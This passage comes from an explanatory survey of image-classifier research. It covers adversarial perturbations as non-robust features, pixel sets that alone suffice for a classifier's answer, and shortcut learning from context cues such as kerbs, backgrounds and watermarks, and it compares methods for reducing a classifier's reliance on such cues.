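To test their argument, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong. They slightly perturbed each picture so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labeled it with that class. A picture might still look like a dog but be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

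In one version, each new label was random, so the visible content hardly predicted the label. In the other, a fixed rule gave all pictures of a given class the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible content would misclassify ordinary pictures. The table shows the accuracy on ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10 and from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

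| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, even though the visible content pointed to the wrong class. It must therefore have learned something useful from the perturbations.

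The argument would also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often misleads another, since both may have learned the same faint regularities. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also misled most often by perturbations computed for the original ResNet-50.

In another experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to resist perturbations. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was also considerably resistant. This suggests that the vulnerability depends on the pictures as well as the training method.

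### Replies to the argument

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to repeat and criticise the experiments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports no failed attempts to reproduce the results, even though two of the researchers who tried had been sceptical. The researchers disagreed mainly about how to interpret the results.

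In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of visible features. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, using only features that small changes could not reverse. With random labels, it got 23.5% of ordinary test pictures right, so visible features may explain part of the 63.3%. With the fixed rule, it got only 6.81%, worse than guessing. The result for the fixed rule is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

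Nakkiran showed that some perturbations contain no useful features. He produced perturbations that misled one network 98.6% of the time but misled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, whereas standard perturbations misled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his perturbations, the network trained on the relabelled pictures classified only 2.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. It gave 75.9% of them the class that the relabelling rule had assigned, so it had learned the visible content.

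Even with standard perturbations, 23.7% of answers in the same test were correct and 40.4% followed the relabelling rule. With another measure of perturbation size, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. So whether a network learns more from the perturbation or from the visible content depends on the set-up.

Nakkiran also found that a network can be fragile even when the pictures contain no fragile patterns. He trained a ResNet-18 on nearly black and nearly white pictures, 10% of which had the wrong label. A simple rule based on brightness would withstand very large changes to these pictures. The network learned a robust rule at first, but after it memorised the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed almost all of its answers on test pictures.

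Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many perturbations exploit useful features, not that all do. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their explanation of transfer, since the ones without useful features did not mislead other networks.

Another comment, by Eric Wallace, showed that a network trained on another network's mistakes, without any perturbations, can also do well on ordinary pictures. The wrong labels a network chooses evidently contain information about what it has learned, so some of the accuracy in the original experiment may have come from the network that guided the relabelling. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that non-robust features are one case of a more general problem, in which networks rely on superficial correlations. Kerbs and camera traces would be other cases.

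Later work has not settled the matter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were useful for training with labels but much less so for several methods that train without them. They therefore describe these features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. They also found that networks trained without labels on robust features alone were still largely vulnerable to perturbations.

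Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial perturbations work because of how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting features share units, which is called superposition. Each feature then slightly affects others, and a perturbation can combine many of these small effects into a large one. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 units, more sharing generally made the network more vulnerable, and training against perturbations reduced the sharing. In a ResNet-18, the researchers could not control the sharing or measure it directly, so it is unclear how much sharing contributes to the vulnerability of real image classifiers.

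Ilyas and colleagues' results support a link between adversarial perturbations and shortcuts, because both can depend on cues that lower the training loss. But a shortcut cue such as a kerb is a regular feature of streets, whereas a perturbation may partly exploit chance results of how one network was trained.

### Small sets of pixels that are enough for an answer

Unaltered pixels can also be meaningless to people and still determine a network's answer. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for minimal sufficient sets of pixels. A set S is sufficient for a class if the network gives that class at least a chosen probability τ when everything else is masked:

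probability of the class, given only S ≥ τ

A subset of an image's pixels is minimal if the network needs every pixel in it to reach the confidence threshold τ. On CIFAR-10, networks needed on average less than 5% of an image's pixels (at most about 51 of 1,024) to give their answer with 99% confidence.

The researchers then removed pixels from every picture, starting with those that mattered least to a network's answer, until exactly 5% remained. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks.

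| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | Full pictures | 95.2% |
| Full pictures | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full pictures | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people classified 100 pictures reduced to the selected 5% and were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Colours such as the blue of the sky probably helped them.

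On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9.1% of a picture's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and many of these pixels were near the borders. A network of the same design, trained on only 10% of the pixels in each picture, correctly classified 71.4% of similarly reduced test pictures, compared with about 77.5% of full pictures for the original network.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the small sets of pixels are real statistical patterns in the data. But an existing network chose the pixels using the whole picture, so their positions may indicate the class it predicted. A new network could then learn to classify the sets from those positions. Random pixels control for the amount of information but not for what the positions reveal. A network trained on full pictures also classified only 26% to 29% of the sets correctly when a different network had chosen them, so many of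 the sets are sufficient only for the network that chose them.

These pixel sets fall between the two rows of the grid, because their content comes from ordinary pictures but their selection depends on a model. Some of them can be named. On ImageNet, the sufficient pixels included the edge of the plate and the table for "pizza", bamboo for "giant panda" and sky for "traffic light", which are all semantic shortcuts or at least parts of them.

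### Other cases that blur the boundary

People may also recognise more in a computed pattern than the grid suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they chose correctly at rates well above chance. Picking a label from a list is easier than naming a cue unprompted, so this doesn't show that they would have noticed anything wrong. But whether a person can name a cue is partly a matter of degree.

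The distinction between found and computed cues is also a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues pasted in patches from natural pictures, but they selected the patches for their ability to mislead a classifier. *Natural Adversarial Examples*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, collects whole, unaltered photographs that classifiers misclassify. This selection makes errors look more frequent than they are in everyday use, but the cues do occur in real photographs.

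Written words are another natural cue. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and other researchers showed that attaching a written label to an object can make CLIP identify it as the thing named on the label. Words visible in a picture probably often matched its description in CLIP's training data, so reading them would help except when the words are wrong. A label is an ordinary object that people can read, so it belongs with the kerb in the grid, even when someone adds it to deceive the classifier.

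### Whether training against perturbations removes semantic shortcuts

The standard defence against perturbations is adversarial training, which computes the loss after the most damaging permitted change to each image, so the network must learn to classify the changed image correctly. In the invented example, changes of up to 0.02 per pixel are enough to make the faint pattern useless. The kerb keeps a contrast of at least 0.26 and remains almost as informative as before, so adversarial training does not push the network to ignore it.

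Adversarial training may even lead the network to rely more on the kerb. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 street pictures, an ideal classifier would not predict "car" from a kerb alone, since it could also use a signal from the car itself. But suppose that signal depends on fine detail that a small perturbation can erase, and adversarial training makes the network stop using it. If the kerb is the only cue left, the best prediction for every picture with a kerb is "car", because 80% of those pictures contain one. That prediction is wrong for the 100 empty streets, so the kerb, previously only a spurious cue, is now a harmful one.

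If small changes can remove the contextual cue but not the car signal, adversarial training should instead reduce reliance on context. The overall effect has to be measured in experiments. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) reported a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness, in which adversarially trained classifiers relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did.

Other results show that adversarial training does not remove the problem. Neuhaus and colleagues found their graffiti and bird feeder shortcuts using an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Carter and colleagues found small, meaningless sets of pixels that were enough for a confident answer from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They show examples but do not compare how common such sets are in this network and in ordinary ones, so it is unclear whether the training made them rarer.

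Camera traces are a more promising target, because a small change to the pixels can erase many of them. Stojnić and colleagues tried simpler alterations of the training pictures instead of adversarial training. A combination of blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced a ResNet-50's sensitivity to camera and processing settings, and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. These alterations would leave a kerb visible, although they might weaken cues that depend on colour.

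### Consequences for security

Someone has to compute an adversarial perturbation, but a semantic shortcut can cause an error without an attacker because the street already contains the cue. Rosenzweig and colleagues' ResNet classified some empty streets as "car" before anyone inserted a patch. A developer who considers only deliberate attacks will miss such errors.

An attacker can also exploit a semantic shortcut by placing an ordinary object in front of the camera. The attacker has to guess which objects the network associates with the class, but doesn't need to control individual pixels or have access to the network's weights. Four classifiers labelled graffiti "freight car", which suggests that shared training pictures make such guesses easier. This method is less reliable than a computed attack. Inserted shortcut patches changed the ResNet's answer at only about one position in ten,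 while Nakkiran's standard perturbations succeeded more than 99% of the time against the network he computed them for.

Shortcut patches are also harder to detect than adversarial perturbations. A program that screens pictures for attacks looks for signs that ordinary pictures lack, and a perturbation may leave such signs inside the network. Gorton and Lewis used a tool that separates a network's internal values into individual features. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, ordinary pictures activated about 126 features on average, and strongly perturbed ones about 351. A weaker attack activated only 128, so a detector based on this count would miss it. A real trash can at the roadside has normal pixels, edges and lighting, and would presumably activate the same features as the trash cans in the training pictures.

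Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change smaller than ε can alter the network's answer for a given picture. Adding a trash can changes many pixels by far more than ε, so the proof does not cover it. The proof also does not guarantee that the answer is correct. It could hold for a classifier that labels an empty street "car" because of the kerb.

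## What reduces the reliance on context

Developers need methods that target the shortcut, since adversarial training does not reliably stop a classifier from labelling an image "car" because it contains a kerb. They can change how they train the network, modify it after training, or start from a network pretrained on other images or on text. Most of these methods work only if the developer already knows what the shortcut is. Some also lower accuracy on ordinary street images, where a kerb is a useful clue.

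### Balancing the groups

The invented set of 1,000 street pictures contains 400 with a car and a kerb, 100 with a car but no kerb, 100 with a kerb but no car, and 400 with neither. The two groups of 100 are the exceptions to the rule "kerb means car". The simplest correction, subsampling, keeps 100 pictures from each of the four groups and discards the other 600. Kerbs are then equally common with and without cars, so a kerb is no longer evidence of a car.

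Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps all the pictures and changes what training minimises. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the whole set. Group DRO lowers the loss of the group with the worst results:

worst-group loss = max over groups g of (average loss of the pictures in group g)

Suppose a network detects only kerbs and gives a probability of 0.8 to the class the kerb suggests. Its loss is 0.223 per picture in the two large groups and 1.609 in the two small ones, or 0.500 on average. A second network ignores the picture and gives each class a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.693 in every group. The first network has a lower average loss than the second but a higher worst-group loss. A network can get below 0.693 in all four groups only by using something other than the kerb.

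Delzer and Bender explain that group DRO needs strong regularisation, such as penalising large weights or stopping training early, because a large network can memorise the exceptions. It also needs a group label for every training and validation picture, so someone would have to record whether each street picture shows a kerb.

Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, needs fewer labels. It assumes that the network has learned to detect both cars and kerbs, and that only its last layer gives kerbs too much weight. Developers freeze all the earlier layers and retrain the last one on a small set of pictures with groups of equal size, preferably pictures the network hasn't seen. Only this set needs group labels. In the original experiments, it was about a quarter the size of the training set.

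Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, tested last-layer retraining on pictures of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared next to nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set and none of the malignant ones. A ResNet-18 recognised only 37% of malignant lesions when the researchers inserted a patch into the picture. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised this to 51%. Switching off the units that responded mainly to patches, and then retraining, raised it to 56%.

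Much of this gain may be unrelated to the patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose even more, from 57% to 75%, while accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 92% to 81%. The retrained layer apparently predicted "malignant" more often overall, probably because the balanced set contained a larger share of malignant lesions than the original. Le and colleagues also found units that responded to the lesion in some pictures and to the patch in others. Changing the weight of such a unit alters the influence of both the lesion and the patch, which limits what retraining the last layer alone can correct.

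### Correcting one of two shortcuts

Group labels cover only the cues that someone thought of. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the pictures contain a second shortcut. It introduces UrbanCars, a dataset in which a classifier has to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. Each car stands in front of an urban background (such as an alley or crosswalk) or a country one (such as a forest road or field road). To its right is an urban object, such as a fire hydrant or stop sign, or a country one, such as a cow or horse.

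In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of the pictures. The two cues vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither does in 0.25%. The test set contains all combinations equally often. The researchers calculated ordinary accuracy by weighting the test results according to how common each combination was in training. They then measured how many percentage points accuracy dropped when one or both cues conflicted with the car.

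| Method | Cues labelled for training | Ordinary accuracy | Drop, background conflicts | Drop, object conflicts | Drop, both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
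| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

With labels for both cues, group DRO raised accuracy in the hardest case from 28.4% to 75.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 points. Last-layer retraining lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points and reached only 44.5% in the hardest case. Subsampling had the lowest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 71.1%, presumably because cutting every group to the size of the rarest one left so few pictures.

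When the researchers labelled only the background, group DRO reduced the reliance on backgrounds but more than doubled the drop caused by a conflicting object. Labelling only the object had the opposite effect. The researchers compare this to Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. A likely reason is that the unlabelled cue still matched the car in 95% of the pictures and was probably easier to learn than the car's shape.

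Correcting one shortcut still helped when both the background and the object conflicted with the car. With only the background labelled, group DRO classified 39.5% of these pictures correctly, about 10 points more than ordinary training. The harm occurred in pictures where only the background matched the car.

The A2D2 car classifier could easily run into the same problem. A developer could use kerb labels from the dataset's masks to balance the training set, but the network might then rely more on hedges or building fronts.

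Some methods try to avoid labels by guessing which pictures are the exceptions. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains a network briefly, treats the pictures it gets wrong as exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second network. On UrbanCars, the result depended on how long the first network trained. After one pass through the training set, the second network's drop was 8.1 points for a conflicting background and 13.3 for a conflicting object. After two passes, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3.

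Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which an ordinary network learned the cues. After one pass, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%, so its mistakes were mostly on pictures with an unusual background. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%, and the method corrected the object shortcut instead. No single stopping point identified the exceptions to both shortcuts. The researchers also used group labels for the validation pictures to decide when to stop the final training, so even these methods needed some labels.

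### The watermark on ImageNet cartons

Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in ImageNet, where they had found a new shortcut. Many training pictures of the class "carton", a cardboard box, have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the validation pictures of cartons has one. The researchers put a transparent watermark with different Chinese text on every validation picture and called the result ImageNet-W.

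The watermark lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on images of cartons by 40 points. Across the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

The shortcut explains only part of this drop. The ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, while the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The text also covers the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, which may explain many of the other errors. A rise in accuracy on cartons is clearer evidence of the shortcut, because hiding part of a carton should make it harder to recognise.

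To correct the shortcuts, the researchers froze the ResNet-50 and retrained its last layer on edited pictures. One set of edits repainted pictures in other styles to reduce the reliance on texture, and another replaced backgrounds. Each set reduced the reliance on the shortcut it targeted, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures. Repainting also increased the background gap from 5.19 to 5.66 points. This gap is the accuracy lost when a random background replaces one from the same class. The evidence that correcting one shortcut strengthens another is therefore much better for UrbanCars than for ImageNet.

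### The last-layer ensemble

To correct several shortcuts at once, Li and colleagues trained several last layers on the same features. They trained one on the original pictures and each of the others on pictures with one kind of edit, such as added watermarks or replaced backgrounds. They also trained a layer to recognise which edit a picture had undergone, and its output determines how much each last layer contributes to the class scores for a new picture. A picture with a watermark gets most of its score from the layer trained on watermarked pictures.

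On UrbanCars, the ensemble's ordinary accuracy was 96.7%, 0.9 points lower than with ordinary training. Accuracy dropped by 2.1 points when the background conflicted with the car's class, 2.7 when the accompanying object did, and 5.9 when both did. On ImageNet, the ensemble lost 0.14 points of ordinary accuracy, while the drop caused by the watermark shrank from 25.4 to 6.2 points and the background gap from 5.2 to 3.8.

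The method needs no group labels for training, but the developer has to know every shortcut and be able to edit each one without damaging the object. Adding a watermark or swapping the background of a composited picture is easy, but removing all the kerbs from real street photographs would require something like the object-removal program that Shetty and colleagues used.

The tests also favour the ensemble because they use the same kinds of edit as its training. The accuracy drop shrank by 8.4 points on repainted pictures, but by only 1.3 points (from 56.2 to 54.9) on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions that are not edited photographs. The ensemble may therefore help much less with shortcuts that look different from the edits.

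### Muting features in a trained network

A developer can remove the cue from a classifier's internal features without retraining the classifier. Switching off single units would also remove useful information, because many units respond to several things. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues separate the features before removing the cue.

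They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates the classifier's features into a longer list of units and then reconstructs the original features from this list. Its loss has two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the units

The second part keeps most units inactive for any given picture, which encourages each unit to represent one thing. The researchers then calculate how strongly each unit's activity correlates with the cue across pictures with and without it. They set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the features and pass them to the classifier's unchanged last layer. SpuFix also corrects a classifier without retraining, but it acts on the class score rather than on the features.

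The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four groups. Labels are counted per group, so 25 labels means 100 labelled pictures in total. The cue in the skin lesion pictures was a coloured bandage.

| Network and pictures | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining, 25 labels | Last-layer retraining, 200 labels | Muting, 25 labels | Muting, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 20.6% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
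| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 52.8% | 58.9% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 50.3% |

For the ResNet-50, last-layer retraining needed about 200 labels per group to match muting with 25. Muting also worked with labelled pictures from only one class. With 25 waterbirds on water and 25 on land, accuracy on the worst group reached 81.8%. The results were weaker for AlexNet, a much older network. On Waterbirds, muting helped less than retraining, and on skin lesions, retraining overtook muting once there were more labels. AlexNet's features may mix the cue and the object too thoroughly for the autoencoder to separate them.

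Accuracy stayed about the same until Ahsan and colleagues had muted more than 70% of the units. They point out that this makes the percentage to mute easy to choose. It also means that the classifier can do without most of the units, so it would be useful to compare these results with muting random units, which the paper doesn't do.

It also doesn't report ordinary accuracy. On skin lesions, the ResNet-50's average accuracy over the four groups rose from 71.6% to 83.0%, but all groups in the test set were the same size, so the cue didn't help predict the class. A classifier that stops using a cue loses no accuracy on such a test, although it might on pictures where the cue is still informative.

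### Weakening regions of the picture at test time

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, also leave the classifier's weights unchanged, but they adjust its features at selected positions in the image. They choose these positions using two more networks, which they train on balanced groups. One is a reference network for the same task, and the other predicts the cue, such as the type of background.

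They compute heatmaps for all three networks. A region counts towards the shortcut if the classifier's heatmap agrees there with the cue network's in a way that the reference network's heatmap doesn't explain. It counts towards the task if the classifier's heatmap agrees with the reference network's in a way that the cue network's doesn't explain. Each position thus gets a shortcut value s and a task value t, both between 0 and 1, and the researchers rescale its features:

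new feature = old feature × (1 − s) × (1 + t)

A position with s = 1 contributes nothing, and one with s = 0 and t = 1 counts double. The values can come from a single picture, but averaging them over pictures with similar maps worked better in most cases.

On Waterbirds, where 98% of the training backgrounds matched the bird, a vision transformer's accuracy differed by 41.6 points between its best and worst groups. The adjustment reduced this gap by 9.7 points and raised average accuracy from 81.4% to 85.1%. Repeating it five times, with new heatmaps each time, reduced the gap by 17.7 points. The improvement depends on which positions are weakened, since scrambling them increased the gap by 7.1 points.

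The results varied between datasets. For a ResNet-50 trained to detect fluid around the lungs, the average reduction was only 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across four trained networks. Cues that affect the whole picture, such as the staining of a tissue sample, are also hard to remove by weakening regions.

Achara and colleagues also tried covering the shortcut regions in the picture itself. This widened the gap in seven of ten combinations of dataset and network. The mask itself may be the cause, as it was for the garden spider, so an internal adjustment may be safer.

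However, the method is an odd way to repair a classifier because it requires a reference network that already relies less on context. On Waterbirds, the reference network had a gap of only 6 points, compared with about 24 for the adjusted classifier after five rounds. A developer who has the 10,000 balanced, labelled pictures needed to train the reference network could simply use that network instead. The method makes more sense for an auditor who wants to check whether certain regions affect a fixed classifier's answers. Like Ahsan and colleagues, the researchers measured accuracy on balanced test sets, so any loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is unknown.

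### Corrections compared under the same conditions

Researchers who introduce a correction usually choose the data they test it on and the methods they compare it with. Delzer and Bender applied five corrections to the same trained ResNet-18 networks, under conditions meant to resemble medicine, where data are scarce. They used nine training sets from five collections, including tissue samples in which the hospital's staining predicted cancer and faces in which gender predicted hair colour. Eight of the sets had only 800 pictures, including eight in each rare group.

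Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three methods based on explanations of the network:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that distinguishes pictures with the cue from pictures without it, and removes that direction from every picture.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to edit a picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If the edit removed only a kerb and the car is still there, the edited picture joins the training set with the label "car".

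The table averages their nine results for each method. All methods except CFKD used correct group labels.

| Correction | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest group average on six of the nine sets, but unlike the other methods, it had help from a teacher, a network trained on unbiased data that stood in for a human expert. A real expert would have had to judge about 4,000 edited pictures for each set of 1,000 training and validation pictures. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by other researchers would be valuable.

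Only group DRO and P-ClArC raised the group average on all nine datasets. On one of the tissue datasets, last-layer retraining did best, raising the average from 75.4% to 81.8%, while CFKD did not improve it and RR-ClArC lowered it slightly.

The low average for last-layer retraining is partly due to the set-up. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained on pictures from the original training set, usually 32 in total. The networks had already memorised most of these pictures, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. On the one dataset with 93 pictures per group, the method raised the group average from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Last-layer retraining can therefore work, but it needs more exceptions than many small datasets contain.

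In practice, correct group labels are rarely available. Delzer and Bender tried to generate them with SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method that found the source tag on the horse pictures. It worked well for a simple cue, the brightness of a plain background, but produced no usable labels when the cue was gender. In one dataset with a watermark of varying strength, only 20% of the pictures SpRAy assigned to a rare group belonged there. On one dataset, RR-ClArC raised the group average from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with automatic ones.

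Even with correct labels, the choice of settings depended partly on luck. Most validation sets contained two pictures from each rare group, so accuracy on each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With so few examples, a developer can't reliably tell which correction worked.

### Larger and language-trained models

A network trained on far more pictures, or on pictures with text, might rely less on context without any special correction. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with models from 2023 and earlier. CLIP picks the class whose name best fits the picture. Two versions of it, trained on different data, had background gaps of 3.7 and 4.5 points, while a transformer of similar size trained only on ImageNet had a gap of 6.5 points. But the CLIP versions had lower ordinary accuracy, at 76.6% and 72.8% compared with 79.7%.

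The watermark still raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 percentage points, or six pictures, compared with 34 points for the ImageNet transformer. LAION, the web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, also contains watermarked cartons. A larger web collection can contain the same accidental link as a smaller one because both come from the same websites.

How developers adapt a pretrained model also affects its reliance on context. SWAG is a transformer trained on 3.6 billion pictures with hashtags. When the researchers trained only a new last layer on ImageNet, its background gap was 10.4 points, about twice the 5.4 points of a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet alone. Adapting the whole network reduced SWAG's gap to 4.4 points. Training on the large collection had therefore produced features that a new last layer could easily use as a shortcut. The largest web collections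 did not give the best results on Spurious ImageNet either.

Newer models have not eliminated the effect, as the 2026 background swaps with CLIP-style models and, less clearly, the questions put to GPT-5 showed.

Language can also guide the training of an ordinary classifier. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods, neither of which requires knowledge of the shortcut. Explicit guidance adds a loss term that makes the similarities between pictures match the similarities between text descriptions of their classes. Implicit guidance inserts a frozen part of a language model between the image network and its last layer.

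The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds and on faces in which most women were blonde and most men were not. It also shows ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Women who are not blonde | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
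| Blonde men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 77.6% | 74.1% |

Both methods helped in all four groups that contradicted the shortcut. But with two classes, getting 20% of waterbirds on land right is still worse than guessing, so the background continued to dominate the predictions. Implicit guidance also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.9 points, while explicit guidance did not lower it.

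It is unclear how much of the gain on Waterbirds comes from language. With two classes, the descriptions supply only one number, the similarity between "landbird" and "waterbird". The rest of the extra loss term makes pictures of the same class more similar. This alone could bring waterbirds on land closer to waterbirds on water, regardless of the descriptions.

### When removing context makes a classifier worse

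A correction can lower accuracy because it discards training pictures, as subsampling does, or because it removes useful information. Le and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds give a rough idea of the second loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on sets of equal size in which the background matched the bird in either 95% or 50% of the pictures. At 50%, the background does not help predict the type of bird.

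| Background in training | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched in 95% | 91% | 46% | 99% | 78% |
| Matched in 50% | 83% | 84% | 98% | 98% |

Balanced training raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 38 points but lowered it by 8 points on waterbirds on water, where the background would have helped. Which network is better for waterbirds depends on where they appear when people use the classifier. If p is the share of waterbirds on water, the network that relies on backgrounds is better when:

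0.91p + 0.46(1 − p) > 0.83p + 0.84(1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 0.83. If 95% of waterbirds are on water, as in the original training set, that network gets 88.8% of them right and the balanced one gets 83.1%. For landbirds, the threshold is about 0.95, so relying on the background brings almost no benefit even when the link is very strong. The threshold is probably higher for landbirds because the network recognised them well from the birds alone.

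In a city where nearly all cars stand by kerbs, a balanced classifier, which ignores kerbs, may miss more of the distant or partly hidden cars. But it does better on cars in unusual places and on empty streets. If the classifier's users care more about those cases than about the average, the loss may be worth accepting. If they do not know how often cars and kerbs will appear together where they use it, the balanced classifier is safer, because its accuracy changes much less when a smaller share of cars stand by kerbs.

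Methods that remove a cue from every picture cannot distinguish between these situations. P-ClArC, for example, removes the kerb direction whether fog hides the road or the street is clearly empty. Delzer and Bender note the further risk that a cue that misleads the network about one class may be part of the object for another. A classifier that also had the class "kerb" would need the feature that the correction removes. RR-ClArC can avoid this by applying its penalty only to selected classes.
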